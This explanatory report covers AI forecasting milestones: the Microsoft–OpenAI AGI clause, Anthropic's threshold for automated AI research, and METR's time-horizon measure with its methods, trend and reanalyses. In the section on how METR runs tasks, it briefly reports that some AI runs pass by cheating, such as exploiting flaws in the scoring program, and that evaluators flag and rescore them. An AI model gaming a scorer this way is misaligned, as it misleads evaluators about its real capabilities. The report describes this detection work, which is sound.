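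In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The agreement resolved the problem of who would judge, but it gave the public no test to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

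On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the arrangement with fixed terms. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Forecasters can't replace the milestone with fixed dates, as the companies did to solve their problem, because they are trying to predict when the milestone will be reached.

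### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) ties safety measures to thresholds in what the company's models can do. One threshold serves as an early warning that AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times.

The October 2024 version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, gave two ways to cross the threshold. A model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Alternatively, AI could speed up progress so much that the effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the world's best model grew as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the second condition required growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in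 one year.

A rewrite in February 2026 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The two readings lead to very different conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026).

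Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the current criteria. Anthropic crosses the threshold if a model could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if three things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
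- The trend, if it continued, would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's baseline is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had written there that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already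 crossed the threshold.

Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. This is consistent with METR's finding, because something can be plausible without being likely. No one can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so when an estimate is that close to the threshold, the verdict depends on how sure the judge has to be. There is a good case for acting once a crossing is plausible if the milestone is meant as an early warning, but "more likely than not" would be a fairer standard for both sides of a bet.

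Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's wider findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Three days later, on November 9, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction.

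A good reason to let expectations count is that by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they can a result, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Even for past progress, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

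### Two ways a milestone fails

AI can meet a milestone as worded without having the expected effect. Anthropic used tests of autonomy to help judge whether a model could do a researcher's job. By February 2026 its models had saturated most of these tests, but the company still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Similarly, after GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test, Ng (2026) proposed a replacement in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, because the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI.

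A milestone's intended effect can also occur before its wording is satisfied. The question about weakly general AI was supposed to identify the first system with broad, if modest, abilities. By early 2026 millions of people were using chatbots that could write, program and answer exam questions in most subjects, and most of those people would probably have called them at least weakly general. By Mollick's count, the milestone had still not been reached, because its requirement to explore 24 rooms in a video game had not been met.

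Adding conditions to a milestone helps to prevent false alarms, because a system that can do only one narrow thing is less likely to pass four different tests. But each extra condition is another chance for something irrelevant to delay the verdict. If AI had an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions by a certain date, and the conditions were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting all four. Real conditions tend to be correlated, which makes the drop smaller, but the milestone still isn't reached until the last condition is met.

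### "AI can do remote work", written out

Anthropic's 2024 threshold shows how much work remains even after someone has named a job and an employer. It called for an assessment on "representative tasks", but a stranger would still need to know which tasks, what score and what cost. The labour ministry with the retraining programme could do better. It wants to know when AI could do half of all remote work, whether or not employers have started using it. Its milestone might be: "By December 31, 2028, an AI system on general sale can do at least half of the country's fully remote jobs, about as well as the people who do them and at no greater cost." These rules would go with it:

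1. Employers must be able to buy the system by December 31, 2028. The seller may add any software it likes but must use the same set-up for every job.
2. In January 2027 the national statistics office draws 400 jobs at random from those that people did entirely remotely in 2026, and keeps the list secret. Every worker's job has the same chance of selection.
3. For each job, the office picks 20 recent assignments at random from an employer's records, with the files, messages and unclear requests that came with them.
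4. A person with one to five years' experience in the job does the same 20 assignments.
5. The person and the AI get the same instructions and the same answers to their questions. Nobody may correct the AI's work or choose among its attempts.
6. Two experienced workers in that occupation, who don't know which results came from the AI, decide whether the employer could use each one without corrections. A third settles disagreements. The AI passes the job if its number of usable results is no more than three below the person's.
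7. The AI's total price for the 20 assignments, including failed attempts, must not exceed the person's pay and overheads for the same work.
8. The AI reaches the milestone if it passes at least 200 of the 400 jobs in a test that the office completes by June 30, 2029. Sellers' own results don't count.
9. Three judges with no stake in an AI company or in the forecast apply these rules by majority vote. The office names them before anyone makes a forecast, and they publish the result for every job.
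10. If the office can't run the test, the judges use the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, with a threshold of 50%. If that has closed too, the forecast is void, which is different from "no".

The margin in rule 6 allows for luck. Suppose the assessors would accept 80% of the person's work and 80% of the AI's. With only 20 assignments, the AI would still score below the person about 42% of the time, but with the margin it would fail only about 8% of the time. The margin also lets some weaker systems pass. An AI whose work the assessors accept 65% of the time would pass slightly more often than not. A stricter test would need more assignments per job.

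The number of jobs matters for a similar reason. If an AI could pass exactly half of all remote jobs, it would pass between 45% and 55% of the jobs in about 95% of random samples of 400. With samples of 100, the range would be 40% to 60%. Rule 8 therefore makes the count in the sample decisive, so nobody can reopen the verdict by arguing about the true share. The test is expensive. If an assignment takes four hours on average, the people in the comparison would need 32,000 hours, about 18 years of full-time work for one person. A ministry could pay for that, but most forecasters have to rely on benchmarks that already exist.

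Some of the rules depend on what the ministry needs. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, for example, would change rule 1 to include unreleased models. The fallback in rule 10 is a compromise, because freelance projects are different from jobs and the index might reach 50% years earlier or later than the main test would. The forecasters at least know this before they commit to a forecast.

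The milestone could still fail in both ways. An AI might complete 20 separate assignments but be unable to hold the job for a year, because it forgets what a client wanted in March or misses work that nobody assigned. The opposite failure would be worse for the ministry. Suppose one person using AI can do the work of five, but the AI can't do any of the five jobs alone. Rule 5 bars that person's help, so the AI would fail the test for all five jobs even though four of the workers had lost their jobs. To catch this, the ministry would need a separate forecast, such as one of how many people employers need for a given amount of work.

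## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

The labour ministry's test would take about 32,000 hours of human work. METR used about 2,500 hours to build a narrower measure, the time horizon, which covers mostly software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI is expected to complete at a given success rate, and METR reports one for 50% and another for 80%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, starts with the typical result that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means METR expected it to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

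Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wanted to put GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale as the best models of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks do this badly because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models score near the maximum on easy ones. The time a human takes can be measured for easy and hard tasks alike. In an announcement with the same title, METR (2025) gave another reason to focus on length: AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps.

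Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of using human time. But Ngo's t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while a time horizon describes an AI's success on one set of tasks and doesn't require it to outperform people.

### Tasks, people and runs

METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks that a computer program can score. The 2025 collection had 170. Of these, 66 were single steps in a software developer's work, which take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

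| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, by writing code for graphics chips |

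A long task has to be a single piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the problems up. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

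METR then hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. On the HCAST tasks, METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes an hour and the other takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow person affects the result less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a revised version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports that the geometric mean also predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average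 does.

The researchers leave out people's failed attempts because many failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they could expect to earn more. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. RE-Bench needed a different rule because everyone was told to spend eight hours and get the best score they could. An AI succeeds on a RE-Bench problem if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

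Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it run commands and write code, and adjusts this set-up using separate practice tasks. It then runs the model on every test task six times (eight in the original study), with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

Some runs get a passing score by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. They also check that the model had a large enough text budget to show what it could do. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

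### Fitting the curve

At this point METR has a human time for each task and a record of how often the AI succeeded at it. It fits a curve to these results using the formula

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and the formula gives 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

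The formula is easier to read as odds. An AI's odds of success are (h/t)^β, so with a slope of 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of 2 to 1. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. An AI with that 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours, or about 71 minutes. If the slope were 1 instead, the 80% horizon would be 12 × 1/4 = 3 hours.

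| Length of task | Success with β = 0.6 | Success with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

These AIs suit different employers, even though both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours. An employer who needs four out of five attempts to succeed could give the AI with the steeper slope tasks more than twice as long as the other's. But an employer who can tolerate many failures, and wants an occasional success on a very long task, should prefer the AI with the flatter slope. Quoting the 50% and 80% horizons together shows this difference, because the slope can be calculated from them.

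The difference was already large for real models in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August measurements of GPT-5 as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Across the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1. The two horizons grew at almost the same speed, though, so the choice between them mattered much more for describing a model than for describing the trend.

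Many employers need a success rate above 80%. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about 7 minutes for the AI in the table with a slope of 1, and at about 20 seconds for the one with a slope of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result a lot.

### Why longer tasks are harder

One explanation is that a long task gives an AI more chances to make a fatal mistake. Toby Ord considers a simple version of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An AI with about a 94% chance of working for an hour without failing would have a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be just under 4 hours.

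METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit this pattern well, since they put its 80% horizon at little more than an hour. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in how hard they are for AI. For example, METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

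A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects the mix of tasks. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task once, trying again may not help, because it may always fail that task.

### Doubling every seven months

In the original study, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had one of about 50 minutes. That is about ten and a half doublings, or roughly one every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time using all the leading models, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The revised paper gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

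They are more confident in this rate than in the horizon of any one model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon at once. A later reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), also found that errors in the human times affected the doubling time less than they affected the horizons.

By late 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks, and only 14 of the tasks took people eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the collection to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. It had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

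METR also tested 14 models again. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Model | 2025 tasks | 2026 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same as before. METR had moved to different testing software, which made a small difference, but most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance. The estimates fell for the oldest models in the table and rose for the newest, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, equivalent to horizons growing about 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused the earliest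 models' old results instead of testing those models on the new tasks.

Horizons are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's on the new tasks and 2.1 times as long on the old ones. Comparing GPT-5's result from a 2025 article with Opus 4.5's from a 2026 article mixes the two versions and gives a ratio of 2.3.

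Even within one version, equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

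The expanded collection also became too easy within months. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Common misreadings

People often misinterpret METR's chart of time horizons against release dates, according to MIT Technology Review coverage summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, but the name encourages people to think it measures how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and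 don't have to look up as much. An AI that runs all night doesn't necessarily have a long horizon, since a person might have done the same task in ten minutes.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an AI with that horizon on them may fail at a two-minute task of another kind.

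Even within software, METR compares AI with people who know the field but not the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Employees who know a project well can be much faster. METR gave a few real requests from one of its own software projects to both the project's maintainers and outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

One request was to add simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, and a contractor needed 93 minutes. Three AI models, the best of them OpenAI's o1, attempted it about 30 times and never fully succeeded. Across the requests, contractors' times predicted the AI models' results better than maintainers' times did. But the models had different difficulties from the contractors, who often didn't know the project's tools. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

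By those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. The experiment was too small to give a general conversion rate, and the tasks in METR's main collection need less background knowledge than these requests did. Still, a manager who compares a model's horizon with an experienced employee's working day is likely to overestimate the model.

An AI can also have a longer horizon than a professional without being better than the professional. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, the people's 50% horizon came out at about an hour and a half, even though METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is too low because so many people stopped early for the sake of their pay.

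An 8-hour horizon refers to software tasks that would take a newcomer eight hours. The misreading that matters most to a labour ministry is that AI with this horizon can do a day's work, and so can do any job one day at a time. An experienced accountant's day involves different work and more experience than those tasks assume, and most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's tasks are much tidier. A single mistake rarely does much harm, and little changes in the background while the AI works. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes or resources are limited, and found that AI did worse on the messier ones even after accounting for length. AI improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

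Finally, METR's chart leaves out some leading models because METR has limited capacity, so a gap in the chart doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Few of them included measured human times for every task, so METR often had to estimate these from other information, such as how long a contest allows for each question. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed that the model's slope was the average from the software study and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

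For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of the time had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months, so the software results were not a fluke. On tasks that involved using websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

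Some of that gap may have come from clumsy tools. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, had found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. METR found the slowest progress in Tesla's self-driving software, which took about 20 months per doubling.

The method doesn't work when longer tasks aren't harder. For questions about videos, the length of the video makes little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, and a question about an hour of film may need no more reasoning than one about a minute. METR left these benchmarks out of its main analysis. Price was also a poor substitute for time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark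 of real freelance programming jobs, o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs than on the cheap ones.

*BRIDGE* (2026), which tries to use AI results to predict how long tasks take people, criticises METR's approach for relying on strong assumptions about each benchmark, and argues that these become less dependable as tasks get more varied and open-ended. However, *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and also found rapid growth, with time horizons doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. That supports the view that rapid growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence than a study that timed people, because language models estimated the human times.

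Differences between kinds of work can be far greater than 100-fold. Ord mentions simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI can't. Epoch AI points out that AI, on the other hand, can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A single "general" time horizon averaged across such cases would mostly depend on which tasks someone chose to include.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter for work inside AI companies. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google.

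The benchmarks METR examined provide very little evidence about AI's ability in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. They also included few kinds of work in which AI has a short time horizon, so METR couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in such areas or gets stuck. This is a serious gap for forecasting when AI will automate a whole job, because the date probably depends on whichever part of the job AI learns last.

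## Checking whether a measured time horizon can be trusted

Even for software, a time horizon is an estimate from a few hundred tasks, and small decisions in the analysis can change it by hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a useful example because its 50% horizon, which METR puts at about 12 hours, was the longest METR had published by that March. Anyone using that number needs to know how far off it could be and in which direction.

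### Running out of hard tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR calculates these intervals by resampling. It draws a new collection of tasks at random from the real one, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws from the AI's attempts in the same way and fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, METR discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, and the interval is the range of those that remain. It therefore shows how much the measured horizon depends on which tasks were in the collection.

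The upper end is so high because METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. If a random draw leaves out a few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until well past the longest task. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval, which hid the possibility that the model was far ahead of the trend.

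When a time horizon measurement saturates, the estimate keeps rising but the interval around it widens. In METR's note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, writes that the error was historically about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

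METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A month later, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model tested by METR had failed, and METR could only say that the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend.

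A wide interval can still be informative. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about as long as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier.

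Comparisons between models are also somewhat more reliable than you would expect from their separate intervals. Two models do the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises both horizons. METR may therefore be able to tell two models apart even when their intervals overlap. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### One model, six horizons

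In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, in which Alexander Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon in several ways. The table also includes METR's original estimate from February.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| After METR corrected a mistake in the fitting | 12 h |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
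| Adjusting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The mistake involved regularisation, a technique that stops a formula from following random variation too closely. METR's software penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so its curve starts high, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. METR corrected this on March 3, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Articles from February may quote the old figures.

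### How more successes can shorten a horizon

The 9-hour figure looks like an error, because Barry had only improved the model's results. He changed its occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes and left everything else alone. The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real results and 0.9 for the improved ones, which gives these success rates:

| Length of task | Real results | Every short task passed |
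|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

METR picks the curve that makes the observed results most likely, so a few failures on trivial tasks favour a flatter curve. If a curve gives the model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task, one failure makes the observed results 1,000 times less likely, compared with 50 times for a curve that gives it a 98% chance.

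But each model's curve has only one slope for tasks of all lengths. If it falls slowly among the one-minute tasks, it also falls slowly among the ten-hour ones, so it reaches 50% later. Once Barry removed the slips, a steeper curve fitted better, higher than the old one for tasks shorter than about five hours and lower for longer ones. With more tasks of 20 or 50 hours, the model's actual results would constrain the curve at those lengths. Without them, part of the 12-hour figure comes from mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

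Barry tried other curves that are less sensitive to such slips. One caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, and another uses the same slope for all models. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Barry tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and using the other tasks to predict each model's results on it. The shared slope predicted best, but several others, including METR's own, did almost as well. The data don't clearly favour one curve, so the differences between them are part of the uncertainty. The trend depends less on the choice of curve. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* points out that many different curves still produce exponential growth.

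### Noise in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were exact. Barry compared people who had completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If a task is listed at three hours based on one person's attempt, a typical professional could easily take one hour or nine. Averaging three people's times would narrow the factor to about 1.8. For the tasks whose length METR had to estimate, 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

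These errors tend to make the longest listed times too high, since a task can be near the top of the list because it is long or because someone overestimated its length. This inflates the best models' horizons in particular, because those horizons depend most on the longest tasks.

Barry reduced every listed time above eight hours to eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Barry also added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without any noise. This lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

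### Four tasks worth several hours

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, along with their solutions, so an AI could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, mostly because of four RE-Bench problems in machine learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded on these 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

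Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model is also unusually good at problems that require improving a program's score, so its success may well be genuine. If so, the 7-hour figure is too low. But a horizon that depends so much on four problems out of 228 is weak evidence of how the model would do on a different set.

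Each of these changes leaves the result inside METR's confidence interval. But most lower the 50% horizon, and two together bring it to the bottom of the interval. On this evidence, 12 hours is more likely too high than too low.

### Two outside reanalyses

METR's formula also assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

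The flat stretch, where tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, mainly affects the estimates for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates lie outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch hardly affects a figure like 12 hours. Another could appear at longer task lengths, though. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily past 30 hours, and a check that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal a new flat stretch.

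They also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to. An AI's attempts at a given task all have the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running 228 tasks six times gives 1,368 results, but the evidence is much closer to 228 separate observations. METR's intervals already allow for this, because METR resamples whole tasks and families of tasks.

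In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from late November 2026, allowing for random error in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A shared error matters much more. If the people METR timed were all slower, or all faster, than a typical professional by as much as they usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon, measured at 12 hours, would then really be about 5 or 28 hours.

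The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If an error multiplies all the human times by the same number, it multiplies all the horizons by that number too. Horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours might become 20, 40 and 80 minutes, but they would still double at each step.

ErnestScribbler also looked at the failed attempts that METR leaves out. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Including these failures raised horizons by 28–47%, which would offset much of Barry's correction for noise. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take compared with easier ones, which could also change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

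### "Against the METR graph"

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin argues that people should stop using METR's results altogether. He says that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, who were not typical of software engineers.

On the first point, Witkin mostly uses METR's own evidence that its tasks are tidier than real work. In the original study, no AI succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

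His second point concerns HCAST, which supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, or about three per task. It paid people $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so most people earned more by taking longer.

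METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer. Witkin also notes that METR's own engineers were much faster than its contractors on requests from a project the engineers knew. He concludes that the human times, and therefore the AIs' horizons, are inflated.

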